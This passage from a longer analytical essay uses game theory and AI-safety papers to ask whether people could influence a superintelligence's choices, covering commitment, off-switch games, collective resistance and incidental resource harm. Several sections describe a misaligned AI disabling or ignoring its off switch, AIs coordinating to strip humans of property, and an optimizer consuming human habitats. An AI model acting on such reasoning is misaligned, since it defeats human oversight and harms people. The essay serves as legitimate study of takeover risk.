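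The unconditional strike gives the opposite result. Building over the settlement is better by 100,000 with or without a strike, so no change in the strikers' goals can alter the choice. But the superintelligence could use the same rule in both cases: predict what people will do and choose the best response. That rule is strategic by Wright and Leyton-Brown's definition, which covers how a rule behaves across all games. Premise 3 is about a particular choice, so it can be true of one decision and false of the next even if the superintelligence reasons the same way each time.

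Wright and Leyton-Brown mention a similar complication with two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. A player can work out the equilibrium of such a game from its own payoffs alone, because the opponent's payoffs are the same numbers with the signs reversed. A rule that always did this would be elementary, but it would also treat every game as zero-sum, even those in which both sides could gain.

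### Building the response into the choice

Suppose now that people can see what the superintelligence does before they act. This is a *Stackelberg* game, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who analysed it in 1934. A leader commits to an action, and a follower observes it and picks a best response. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) uses the payoffs below to explain the advantage of leading. The superintelligence and the town are additions to the paper's example. In each cell, the superintelligence's payoff comes first and the townspeople's second.

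| | People leave | People keep working |
|---|---|---|
| **Take the town** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Spare the town** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The superintelligence benefits if people keep working. People who leave at least save their belongings if it takes the town, while people who stay earn a living if it spares the town.

A superintelligence that treated people's behaviour as fixed would take the town, because taking it gives a higher payoff whether people leave (1 rather than 0) or keep working (3 rather than 2). But people who see it take the town will leave, so its payoff is 1. If it spared the town, they would keep working and its payoff would be 2, so treating their behaviour as fixed halves its payoff.

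This is consistent with the earlier result about dominant actions. Taking the town is better in both columns, but each column holds human behaviour fixed, and here people behave differently depending on the action. The influence-and-margin bound allows for such reactions, but these payoffs don't satisfy it, because people's influence is 2 and the margin is only 1.

The superintelligence can find the better action without the circular reasoning drivers face when choosing a side of the road. If *r*(*a*) is people's response to action *a*, the superintelligence only has to find the action that maximizes *u*(*a*, *r*(*a*)). In the example, it compares 1 for taking the town with 2 for sparing it. This calculation has the same form as the choice about the umbrella, with human reactions as part of the surroundings.

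*Oracles & Followers* (Gerstgrasser and Parkes, 2022) shows that this also works for long series of decisions. Its method trains a program to act as the leader in such a game. For each way the leader might behave, the method works out the followers' best responses and scores the leader against them. The leader's highest-scoring behaviour, together with the followers' responses to it, is a Stackelberg equilibrium. Gerstgrasser and Parkes also prove that the leader's problem can be written as a single-agent problem, provided that the followers learn about the leader only by observing what it does in different situations. This single-agent problem has to include the followers' process of adjustment, because a leader that learns by trial and error can fail to settle on a good policy if followers jump straight to their best responses without the leader seeing them adjust.

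So the defence of premise 3 is right about the form of the calculation, but people still affect the result. Suppose the townspeople had wanted to move away for years and would get 2 from leaving even if the superintelligence spared the town. They would leave in either case, so the superintelligence would do better to take the town, which gives it 1 instead of 0. Its payoffs are the same as before, but the human payoffs have affected the result through *r*. By the check above, the townspeople are therefore strategic players, however accurately the superintelligence predicts them.

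Being players doesn't guarantee people good treatment, because a leader that understands their reactions perfectly can offer them only just enough to keep them working. Conitzer shows that the leader can do better still by committing to a lottery. If the superintelligence commits to sparing the town with 51% probability, people expect 0.51 from working and 0.49 from leaving, so they still work. The superintelligence's expected payoff rises to 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49, and it can get as close to 2.5 as it likes by moving the probability closer to one half.

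The leader must also be unable to reverse its choice. Conitzer notes that merely announcing the less tempting action doesn't work. Once people have started work, the superintelligence could raise its payoff by 1 by taking the town after all. People who foresee this will leave, whatever it has promised. *Optimal commitments in auctions with incomplete information* (2015) notes that a leader that can bind itself does at least as well as in a Nash equilibrium, but predicting people well doesn't by itself enable a leader to make a promise they will believe.

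### Agents who don't affect the choice

Something can respond to an action without being a player. A river, for example, responds to a dam by flooding one valley instead of another. An engineer could write down a function *r* for the river's response, just as a superintelligence could for people's responses.

Rivers lack agency. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that a system is an agent if it would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock blocking a pipe wouldn't change shape if the pipe were wider. Both may produce the best possible result for some purpose, but only the firm's behaviour depends on the result it produces.

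Their main example is a mouse on a strip of three icy squares. It starts in the middle and can go left or right, but a quarter of the time it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right gives the mouse a 70% chance of reaching it and going left gives a 30% chance. If an experimenter lowers that probability to 0.1, the mouse will start going left once it has had enough trials to learn of the change. Experiments like this can show which parts of a system make decisions and what those decisions are for.

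The criterion gives less obvious answers for machines. A thermostat wouldn't adapt if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, so it isn't an agent by itself. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together form an agent. People are an easy case, because they usually change their behaviour when someone tells them its consequences have changed.

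This explains why threats and promises can work on people and not on rivers. It also shows how people could remain agents without being strategic players. In the unconditional strike, the workers are agents because they might stop striking if they learned that strikes no longer cut the power. But nothing they decide would change where the superintelligence builds. Kenton and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that changing one agent's decision rule can alter another's best decision rule only if the first decision is strategically relevant to the second by Koller and Milch's test. By that test, the strike is not relevant to the building decision. People secretly planning a revolt would also be agents in every ordinary sense, but their plans might still make no difference to what the superintelligence does.

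Describing people differently, say as collections of cells, might make them look like part of the environment, but it wouldn't change a superintelligence's best action. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision depends on which variables a model includes, so a very detailed physical model might not contain anything that looks like one. But if a perfect simulation of the residents' brains showed that they would oppose the building, the superintelligence should still build around their homes.

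A system can depend on people's reactions even when its designers try to prevent this. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposal to remove any incentive for a recommender system to change the user's opinions by training it on the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of actual clicks. If the designers built that model from past clicks, it already reflects how people change their minds after seeing recommendations, so the system's policy would still adapt to how its recommendations influence people.

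### People as a source of information

Human behaviour changes how well an action turns out, but the superintelligence can also learn about the action from it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study an AI that wants what a particular human wants but isn't sure what that is. The AI can act at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

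Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Only the human knows which. Acting at once has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off has a payoff of 0. If the AI defers, the human allows the action when it is worth +10 and prevents it when it is worth −10, so the expected payoff is 0.6 × 10 = 6, which is 4 more than acting at once.

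The gain disappears if the AI treats the human as a random event. Suppose it thinks the human will allow the action with probability 0.6, whether or not the action is good. Deferring is then worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the AI does better by acting at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a human to a bolt of lightning, which can also shut down a machine but provides no evidence about whether the machine was doing the right thing. Both models of the human can predict the same frequency of shutdowns, but only in the first does the human have a reason for pressing the switch that the AI can learn from.

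The gain also shrinks as the AI becomes more certain. If the payoffs stay the same, it falls in proportion to the probability that the action is bad.

| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Defer | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The last row assumes a human who never makes a mistake. If the AI thinks the action is good with probability *p*, and the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e* whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth 10(*p* − *e*) and acting at once is worth 10(2*p* − 1). For any *p* above one half, deferring is better only if *e* is less than 1 − *p*. An AI that is 60% sure should defer to a human who is wrong less than 40% of the time, but one that is 99% sure should defer only if the human is wrong less than 1% of the time. Hadfield-Menell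 and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let its passenger switch it off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that when people's rationality is limited, an AI will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that an AI that is more uncertain about what the human wants than the evidence justifies is easier to correct but less useful, and that its usefulness falls further when it has more actions to choose from. They also assume that the AI can learn what the human wants only from the human's decision. With other sources of information, an AI might disable its off switch, learn what the human wants and then decide for itself. A superintelligence would probably have many such sources, including everything people have written about what they value.

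All of this depends on the AI wanting what the human wants. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) states this assumption by defining the robot's objective as maximising the human's utility function. If the AI is misaligned, the action might be worth +10 to it in every case. If people would allow the action with probability 0.6, the AI gets 10 by acting at once and an expected 6 by deferring. It learns nothing it cares about from the human's judgment, so the switch only lowers its expected utility.

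A misaligned superintelligence could still learn other things from people. If miners suddenly ran out of a tunnel, it might conclude that the roof was about to fall, and it could benefit from that warning without sharing their goals. It could use a canary's behaviour in the same way. Treating human behaviour as evidence gives it a reason to watch people for as long as they know something it doesn't, but not to let them decide anything.

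Shared goals also make it harder to say who counts as a player. In the off-switch game, the human and the AI have the same payoffs, so we can't change one's without changing the other's. The same problem arose when Kenton and colleagues applied their procedure to a human and a robot with a single shared objective. The procedure attributed every decision to one agent.

### When treating people as fixed backfires

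In the town example, a superintelligence lost out by assuming that people would carry on as before. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that this is a general problem with how developers build AI. They call an approach solipsistic if it treats the world as a fixed source of data, unchanged by other agents' responses to the AI. Developers train a system on past behaviour, but once the system is in use, people, institutions and other AIs adapt to it.

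They imagine a Friday night in San Francisco in 2027, when three competing reservation systems have learned to make phantom restaurant bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and pricing systems respond to the apparent demand. Although every system has done its own job well, restaurants that are officially full have empty tables, and hundreds of people can't get a meal.

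Trivedi and colleagues call this kind of optimization *self-undermining*, because the more an AI exploits a pattern in other agents' behaviour, the more reason those agents have to abandon it. In the example of the town, suppose all the superintelligence's data came from years in which people kept working. It would estimate a payoff of 3 for taking the town but would actually get 1. The difference of 2 is an instance of what Trivedi and colleagues call the train-test-deploy gap.

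Trivedi and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a superintelligence could predict the adaptation, as the Stackelberg leader does. There is no data on how the world responds to a superintelligence until one exists. People who know that a system is predicting them may change their behaviour in response. There are also too many combinations of people, institutions and programs to model them all. Greater capability won't necessarily help, they say, pointing to financial markets, where traders compete away any predictable pattern. And if each side is modelling the other's model, the reasoning has to stop somewhere, which again means treating something as fixed.

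These are serious difficulties for an AI whose success depends on what people do next. Some of them are less serious for a Stackelberg leader. If people respond to an action they have already seen, the leader doesn't need to know what they think it is thinking. It also only needs to predict their behavior well enough to tell which of its options is best. People can still make themselves hard to predict, for example by choosing at random, but the leader can work with probabilities.

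Under extreme asymmetry, though, the superintelligence may not need to predict people at all. Trivedi and colleagues prove that optimization undermines itself when four conditions hold and other agents adapt strongly enough. The other agents must respond in their own best interests, and their responses must change smoothly as the AI's policy changes. The patterns that the AI exploits must depend on those agents carrying on as before. Finally, their adaptation must *harm* the AI. Suppose pushing a policy one step further gains the AI 5 before anyone reacts. If people's reaction lowers its payoff by 7, it ends up 2 worse off, and optimization undermines itself. If their reaction lowers its payoff by only 0.01, it still gains 4.99, even if they have completely changed their lives in response.

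Trivedi and colleagues expect the problem to grow with capability, because a more capable AI exploits people more deeply and gives them a stronger incentive to adapt. But people facing a superintelligence might have a strong incentive to resist and still be unable to harm it by resisting. The real cases that Trivedi and colleagues cite, such as pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high and the stock market's Flash Crash, mostly involve parties that can seriously harm each other, so they are weak evidence about an agent that nobody can harm.

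The objection can also fail because of timing. Trivedi and colleagues observe that AI developers can make changes in days that would take organizations months, and that laws and customs may take years to catch up. If a superintelligence finishes a project before people understand what it is doing, their best response comes too late to affect the result, so treating them as fixed would be accurate for that project.

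They also make an argument that doesn't depend on prediction. Even an AI that foresaw every reaction, they say, would lack legitimacy, because people in open societies are entitled to challenge the decisions that affect them. This argument is partly practical, since an arrangement that people regard as illegitimate stops working when they resist it or withdraw from it. That matters only to an agent that needs their participation. The moral part doesn't depend on power, since it would be just as wrong to overrule people who couldn't resist. But it gives a misaligned superintelligence no reason to behave differently, because such an agent doesn't care whether its actions are legitimate.

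## One person, humanity as a whole and other powerful agents

Premise 1 treats "human actions" as if humanity made one decision, but about eight billion people decide separately. The claim that people barely affect a superintelligence could mean that no single person has much effect on it, which is almost certainly true, or that all people together have little effect, which is much harder to establish. The argument needs the second claim, because payoff influence, *I*, covers everything people could do together.

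Humanity as a whole can influence a powerful agent's decision even when no one person can. Suppose a settlement has 10,000 residents, and each can lower the agent's payoff from building over it by 0.0002. No single resident makes a noticeable difference, but together they can lower the payoff by 2, which was enough to save the settlement in the earlier example.

### Crowds in which nobody counts

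Economists often model a large population as a *continuum*. They treat each player as a point on the line from 0 to 1 and assume that everyone else's payoffs depend only on the share of players who take an action. A single point has no length, so one player who switches doesn't change the share, but if a third of the players switch, it changes by a third.

Let *s* be the share of residents who oppose the building project. The superintelligence's payoff is 1,000,000 − 2*s* if it builds over the settlement and 999,999 if it builds around it, so it should build around the settlement whenever *s* is above one half. That choice can change if most residents change what they want, but not if only one does. By the test of changing only human payoffs, the residents are therefore a strategic player as a group but not individually. The superintelligence can ignore any particular resident but has to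 predict *s*, as a retailer forecasts total demand without considering individual customers.

Real populations are finite, so a continuum is an approximation, and it does not always improve as the population grows. In *When Are Agents Negligible?*, Levine and Pesendorfer (1995) show that when players can react to what others have done, a finite population, however large, can have equilibria radically different from those of a continuum. Their economic examples are a monopolist selling durable goods, a government tempted to abandon the policy it announced, and a corporate takeover.

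### A takeover bid

The takeover example is the easiest to work through, and the numbers here are made up. A company has 100 shares, each owned by a different person. A share is worth £10 now. It will be worth £20 if a raider who can run the company better gains control, which takes at least 50 shares. The raider offers to buy shares at a fixed price, and the offer lapses if fewer than 50 owners accept.

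Suppose first that the owners see themselves as a continuum, so each believes their own choice doesn't affect the outcome. If the price is £15 and they expect the bid to succeed, an owner who sells gets £15 and one who holds on has a share worth £20. Everyone prefers to hold on, so the bid fails. The raider can succeed only by offering £20, which leaves no profit. The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart assumed in their 1980 analysis of takeovers that small shareholders can't affect the result.

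With exactly 100 owners and no mistakes, a bid of £11 can succeed. Suppose 50 owners plan to accept. If one of them backs out, the bid lapses and her share is worth £10, so she does better by accepting £11. The other 50 do best by holding on, because their shares will be worth £20. This is a Nash equilibrium in which the raider pays £550 for shares worth £1,000. The bid can also fail in equilibrium, since one acceptance achieves nothing if nobody else accepts. The profitable equilibrium exists however many owners there are. With a million, exactly 500,000 accept.

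Noise does remove it. Suppose each acceptance form has a 10% chance of getting lost in the post. For an average of 500,000 forms to arrive, about 556,000 owners have to accept, and the number that arrive will typically differ from the average by about 224. Any one form then has at most about a 1 in 560 chance of deciding whether the bid succeeds. An owner who accepts gives up a £20 share in nearly every case where the bid succeeds, and in return makes success only slightly more likely. To have an even chance of winning, the raider must offer about £19.96, almost the same as with a continuum of owners.

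An error of 224 forms is tiny compared with half a million, but large compared with one. This illustrates Levine and Pesendorfer's condition that the noise in the total must not disappear too rapidly as the number of players increases. An earlier version, Pesendorfer and Levine (1992), adds that the noise must disappear eventually. In the example, the noise shrinks toward zero as a share of the population, but more slowly than one person's share does.

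The profitable equilibrium also depends on the sudden jump in value at the fiftieth share. *Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999) shows that owners stop being decisive as their number grows if payoffs change continuously with the total and the raider can only make deals in which each small owner has a small effect on that total. Individuals are therefore most likely to matter where there is a threshold, such as the number of absent workers at which a power station has to shut down.

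The shareholders in this example gain from being negligible. The raider can buy each seller's share for £11 if she knows that her refusal would stop the deal, but has to pay nearly the full £20 if no single refusal matters. A superintelligence that needed the agreement of half the population might likewise be able to offer people less if every person's decision counted. If it could simply take what it wanted, it would not have to offer them anything.

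### Watching everyone

Even if a superintelligence observes each person almost perfectly, that may not bring back the case without noise if it responds only to the total. Suppose it misjudges one person in a million, in either direction. Among eight billion people it makes about 8,000 mistakes, which partly cancel, so its count is typically wrong by about 90. One person's action still gets lost in an error of that size. To expect fewer than one mistake in the whole population, it would need an error rate below one in eight billion.

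A powerful agent could also respond to people one at a time. Fudenberg, Levine and Pesendorfer (1998) study one large player who observes each small player's action separately in *When Are Nonanonymous Players Negligible?* They find that, as the number of small players grows, the equilibria still approach those of a game with a continuum of small players if the observations are noisy and the number of actions the large player controls stays bounded.

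The second condition is the doubtful one here. A government choosing among five tax rates meets it however many taxpayers there are, but one that can fine or reward each taxpayer individually does not, because even two treatments per person give 2ᴺ combinations for *N* people. A superintelligence could presumably make a separate decision about each of eight billion people, so this theorem doesn't imply that it would treat them as a crowd. It could give each person a reason to obey, even if no one person's obedience made a noticeable difference to it.

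People trying to resist a much more powerful agent would face a free-rider problem. If resistance succeeds, everyone benefits, including those who took no risks, so each person has a reason to leave resisting to others. Groups that interact repeatedly can overcome this by rewarding those who contribute and punishing those who don't, but they have to know who contributed.

Pai, Roth and Ullman (2014), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, show how much depends on that knowledge. They study signals with *differential privacy*, which roughly means one person's action hardly changes the probability of any signal. If the signals reveal little enough and the players' patience is fixed, people behave in every round almost as they would in a one-off game. Pai and colleagues argue that many ways of monitoring large groups naturally produce such signals.

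Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, give conditions that link the number of players *N*, the amount of information in the signals *K*, and the discount factor *δ*, which is the weight players put on the next round relative to this one. If (1 − *δ*)*N*/*K* grows without limit, players can do no better than by acting almost as if only the present round mattered. If (1 − *δ*)*N* log(*N*)/*K* shrinks to zero, a *folk theorem* holds, which broadly means that patient players can sustain a wide range of outcomes, including cooperative ones. Random audits are enough to do this here. For a million people with a discount factor of 0.99, (1 − *δ*)*N* is 10,000. These are results about limits, so that figure only suggests how much information a group of that size would need in each round. The 2026 version states the first condition as cooperation being impossible if the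 information per person is much smaller than the discount rate.

A superintelligence that watched everyone would have this information and could keep it from them. It might then be able to police people easily while they struggled to organize one another.

### When acting together is easy or hard

An experiment suggests how much organization can matter to someone in power. In *Fairness is What You Can Get Away With*, Gordon and Puurtinen (2025) put 256 students in Finland into groups of four for a 20-round game. Each round, one student in each group, the proposer, divided 100 points, keeping up to 70 and splitting the rest equally among the other three, the responders.

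From the third round, the responders could try to stop the proposer from getting that round's points. Each could put up to 10 points into a shared pot, and more points in the pot meant a higher chance of success, up to 95%. The responders lost the points they put in whether or not they succeeded, but kept the rest. Nobody received the points the proposer lost, so contributing always left a responder worse off in that round. Responders could benefit only in later rounds, if losing points made the proposer more generous, and then all three would gain, including any who had contributed nothing.

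Gordon and Puurtinen varied how easy it was to succeed. In the Easy condition, a small pot gave a good chance of success. In the Medium condition, the chance rose in proportion to the pot. In the Hard condition, success was likely only if all three responders paid the maximum, and in the Impossible condition there was no pot. The offers below are the total points given to the three responders, so an equal split among all four players would be an offer of 75.

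| Condition | Groups | Average offer | Successful rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 | 65.82 | 120 |
| Medium | 12 | 62.63 | 51 |
| Hard | 16 | 52.37 | 5 |
| Impossible | 16 | 51.18 | – |

Proposers responded to the threat before anyone had carried it out. In round 2, when nobody knew about the pot, offers did not differ significantly between the conditions. In round 3, just after the announcement, they averaged 67.35 in the Easy condition and 49.06 in the Impossible condition. Later, losing a round's points had no detectable effect on a proposer's next offer.

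Responders tried to reject offers about equally often in every condition that allowed it: 28% of the time in the Easy condition, 26% in the Medium and 27% in the Hard. Those who tried in the Hard condition contributed an average of 8.24 points, compared with 3.82 in the Easy condition, and almost never succeeded. Proposers treated responders in the Hard condition nearly the same as those who couldn't reject at all.

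This shows a limit of *I* as a measure of power. If all three responders had paid the maximum, they would probably have succeeded in both the Easy and Hard conditions, so the most they could do was similar. Yet the average offer was 13 points lower in the Hard condition. If 2*I* is below the margin, people can't change the superintelligence's choice however well they organize. If it is above the margin, *I* alone doesn't determine the result, which may depend on whether they can act together.

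The experiment is small, and only the difference in average offers between the Easy and Impossible conditions was statistically significant. It also differs from an encounter with a superintelligence in two ways. The responders had a great deal of influence, because they could wipe out everything the proposer kept in a round. And the human proposers gave away 51 points even when nobody could stop them, though the rules required only 30. They may have cared about fairness or followed a habit, and we can't count on a misaligned AI to do either. The difference of about 15 points between the Easy and Impossible conditions is a better estimate of the threat's effect.

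### Protection by other powerful agents

People who can't affect a superintelligence even by acting together might still be safe if another powerful agent cares how the superintelligence treats them. A cat can't do much to a neighbour who wants to be rid of it, but the neighbour may hesitate because of the cat's owner.

Suppose the residents of the settlement are helpless, and building over their homes gives a superintelligence a payoff 1 higher than building around them. If a second superintelligence would impose a loss of 3 on the first for destroying the settlement, building around it becomes better by 2. The first superintelligence now has to predict the second, so its choice is strategic and premise 3 is false. The residents' safety depends on the game between the two superintelligences, but the residents are still not players because nothing they decide changes the result.

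The second superintelligence might care about people for their own sake, or it might be a rival competing for what they produce. The economist Robin Hanson argues that people could live comfortably among AIs even if neither were true. In *Prefer Law to Values* (Hanson, 2009), he compares living among vastly more capable machines to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mostly need the locals to respect their property. Hanson argues that people could likewise live on what they owned if AIs kept the peace with them under the same law that AIs used among themselves. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he adds that humans already use trade, contracts, law and treaties to live peacefully with others who look, talk and act differently.

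His follow-up post, *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, explains why the strong would keep such a law. Short people could kill all the tall people tonight, he says, but they know blond people might be next. Robbing any group takes a lot of coordination, and doing it once makes it easier to do again, so everyone who joins in has more to fear afterwards. Groups well integrated into society are especially hard to attack, because they hear of the plan early and can retaliate or suggest a different victim.

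To illustrate this fear with made-up numbers, suppose an AI owns property worth 50 and would gain 1 by helping to seize what humans own. If the seizure raises the probability of losing its own property by *q*, the AI expects to gain overall only when 50*q* is less than 1, so any *q* above 2% protects the humans. If the humans' property were worth only 0.1 to the AI, any *q* above 0.2% would be enough. People would thus be safer if they became relatively poorer, provided the fear of setting a precedent stayed the same.

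In *Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, Katja Grace asks how much of this would carry over from humans to AIs. Compassion and conformity may not, but two other supports for law don't depend on human nature. Conspirators risk punishment until they have won over a majority, and those who join them have to worry about being the next victims. Grace points out that these supports disappear if one agent is more powerful than all the others combined. They can last even if many people are powerless, as long as there are enough powerful agents to make a conspiracy difficult.

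Grace thinks the main danger is an obvious dividing line between humans and AIs. If every AI expects the others to side against humans, they don't need to risk conspiring. And if no other division is equally clear, robbing humans looks like a special case, so the AIs have less reason to fear a second round. In the example above, *q* falls, perhaps to almost nothing.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building a superintelligence would probably kill everyone, expect AIs to use that dividing line. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs could agree to respect each other's property and leave humans out. People who see a farmer take eggs from his hen don't conclude that he would steal from other farmers. AIs might also be able to inspect each other's minds, or jointly build a new AI that they all trusted,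 so they would rely less on how other AIs treated people when judging them. Yudkowsky and Soares also think there may be only one dominant AI, in which case the question of law among AIs would not arise.

Guive defends Hanson's view in *The case for AI property rights*, a post last edited in January 2026. Guive argues that the other 49 American states could change the constitution and take Alaska's wealth, estimated in the post at roughly a trillion dollars, but that this would undermine confidence in everyone's property. Guive accepts that the argument fails if AIs can easily agree on a different rule, and considers three: property rights only for one superintelligence, only for agents with superhuman powers of coordination, or only for AIs. On the second, Guive doubts that AIs will coordinate perfectly, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves and an AI built jointly to enforce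 an agreement could contain a back door. On the third, Guive expects AIs to develop gradually, with different strengths, inside organizations that also include people, which would make "AIs against humans" a less natural division.

The hen example shows that a legal order can exclude a group and still be stable. Farmers have long respected each other's property rights while giving hens none, and no farmer fears losing his own rights as a result. But farmers never had to take existing legal rights away from hens. Humans already have such rights, so AIs that began under human law would have to agree to change it, and the fear of setting a precedent applies to that change. Hanson's argument is therefore strongest if many AIs of similar strength develop within existing institutions. It is weaker under extreme asymmetry, because the line between AIs and humans becomes more obvious as the power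 gap between every AI and every human grows. Guive likewise thinks expropriation is more likely if a separate and extremely powerful society of AIs suddenly encounters human society.

A protector might also be far away, or outside what the superintelligence takes to be the real world. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposes that if humanity builds a superintelligence that shares its values, humanity should later simulate many worlds on the verge of building AI, and give ten real planets to any AI that takes over a simulated world but spares its people. An AI that spared people without knowing whether it was in such a simulation would lose one planet if it wasn't and gain ten if it was. It would therefore expect to gain by sparing them if it put the probability of being in a simulation above 1 in 11. Soares objects in the comments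 that the number of simulations doesn't matter, and that the proposal depends on whether surviving civilizations would have enough resources to make the offer. He argues that those most like ours might be extremely rare, that more distant ones would have many other doomed populations to save, and that other agents would make competing offers. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, from Yudkowsky and Soares's website, adds that there is no particular reason to expect simulators to favour AIs that treat people well. Matolcsi replies that a successful human civilization is among the most likely to simulate Earth at this moment, but concedes that an AI might not take the idea seriously, or might kill many people while seizing power.

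## Incidental harm and defensive harm

If people can't change a superintelligence's plans and no other powerful agent protects them, whether they come to harm depends on premise 4, that optimization by an agent indifferent to people destroys what they need.

A farmer who drains a marsh to plant wheat kills the frogs that live there. He may also poison the rats because he expects them to eat his grain. The frogs suffer *incidental harm*, which comes from using up or altering what others need, without regard to what they might do. The rats suffer *defensive harm*, which is meant to stop them from interfering. The farmer wouldn't need to poison the rats if they couldn't eat his grain, but draining the marsh kills the frogs even though they pose no threat to him.

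Premise 4 is about incidental harm, the kind the frogs suffer. People who lose power over a superintelligence might be safer from defensive harm but just as exposed to incidental harm.

### Taking from a place the agent doesn't care about

The physicist Frank Tipler has argued that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would ignore humanity. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents a mathematical model for testing claims like this, including the claim that an agent indifferent to a place would probably leave it alone.

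In the model, the universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every time step the agent chooses an action for each region, and the resources it assigns to a region determine what it can do there. Actions may use up or produce resources, which include technology as well as energy and matter. The agent scores the final state of each region, adds up the scores and chooses the plan with the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if every possible final state of that region gets the same score.

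Suppose people live in such a region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for the region a *cheap lunch* if it returns the resources it borrows and yields some extra. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to make and later return it.

Now suppose the agent's best plan that takes nothing from the people's region scores 100. A cheap lunch there would supply enough energy for a plan that scores 103, and the agent can spare the resources the cheap lunch borrows. The people's region adds the same amount to the total score either way, so any plan that takes nothing from it scores at least 3 points below the optimum, and every optimal plan takes something.

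This can remain true even if the agent cares a little about the region. If the region's own score can vary by at most 2, the gain of 3 still outweighs anything the agent could lose there, but if the score can vary by 5, we can no longer use the theorem to predict what the agent will do.

But an agent can take something without destroying everything. Putting a solar panel on an unused roof would satisfy the theorem. To make a region uninhabitable, the agent has to keep taking resources until nothing useful is left.

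Benson-Tilsen and Soares give an example in which it does. Each region is a row of *m* bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or burnt. The agent can burn a bit permanently, which yields one unit of energy, or use one unit to flip a bit between 0 and 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in every region except the people's, which it is indifferent to. As long as the other regions start with at least *m* zeros between them, every optimal plan burns all the bits in the people's region, or all but one. If a plan left two of those bits unburnt and a 0 elsewhere, the agent could do better by burning one of the two and using the energy to flip that 0.

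Giving the agent a stake in the region doesn't preserve it either. If the agent wants 1s there too, it leaves at most one 0 and burns or flips the rest. People attached to their own pattern of 0s and 1s lose it in both cases.

Some of the model's assumptions matter for premise 4. The people's region changes only in response to the agent, so the model assumes premise 3. Because the agent cares only about final states, it has no objection to causing harm along the way. It also always finds the best plan, though Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that real systems would have to approximate.

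Extra resources must also help the agent do better at its goal. A modest goal, such as getting one cup of tea, limits the resources an agent wants only if the agent can be satisfied that it has achieved the goal. An agent that maximizes the *probability* of getting its tea might want a spare kettle in case the first one breaks, a second power supply and a guard on the door.

Finally, an agent has to gain more from the resources than it uses to collect them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think it would. By their figures, a square metre of land receives on the order of 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on an average square metre holds about 100 million joules of chemical energy. That is about ten days of sunlight, and an agent could burn the living matter only once. People's bodies and forests would be a minor resource compared with the land they occupy and the sunlight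 it receives.

Philosophers have questioned how much such results show about real AIs. Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, discusses the model as one of several attempts to formalize the idea that agents with very different goals would all seek power. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that the idea contains some truth but may have limited predictive value, because it isn't always possible to rank an agent's options. The narrower claim about incidental harm requires only that the agent in question has a use for something people need, not that most agents want power.

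### Goals that leave something out

An AI could also do incidental harm while working hard at something people want. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies an AI whose goal includes only some of the things people value.

A hypothetical island has 100 hectares of usable land, divided between factories and farms. The islanders value both, but each extra hectare of either is worth less to them than the one before. The total value to them is the square root of the hectares of factories plus the square root of the hectares of farms. They build an AI whose payoff is the number of hectares of factories.

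| Factory land | Farmland | AI's payoff | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96 | 4 | 11.8 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 96 | 4 | 96 | 11.8 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 10.0 |

At first everyone gains, because the island needed more factories. Beyond 50 hectares the people begin to lose, but the AI's payoff keeps rising at the same rate, so its goal gives it no reason to stop.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles down, everything the goal leaves out ends at its lowest possible level. If any farmland were left, the AI could raise its payoff by converting a little more, so the process wouldn't have settled yet. The AI has no hostility toward farms and converts them because it can use their land.

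How much people suffer depends on how low their welfare can fall. In the table, they lose less than a third of the best possible value because the formula assumes they can still live on an island without farms. If they starve on fewer than 10 hectares of farmland, they lose everything.

A second theorem gives two conditions under which the damage has no limit. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either physically impossible or bad for people. Second, at least one thing omitted from the AI's objective must be able to fall low enough. If both conditions hold, then however bad an outcome we name, the optimization eventually leads to one at least as bad. The first condition fails if people are always willing to swap one thing for another at the same rate. If a hectare of factories were always worth exactly as much to the islanders as a hectare of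 farms, the AI could convert the whole island without making them worse off.

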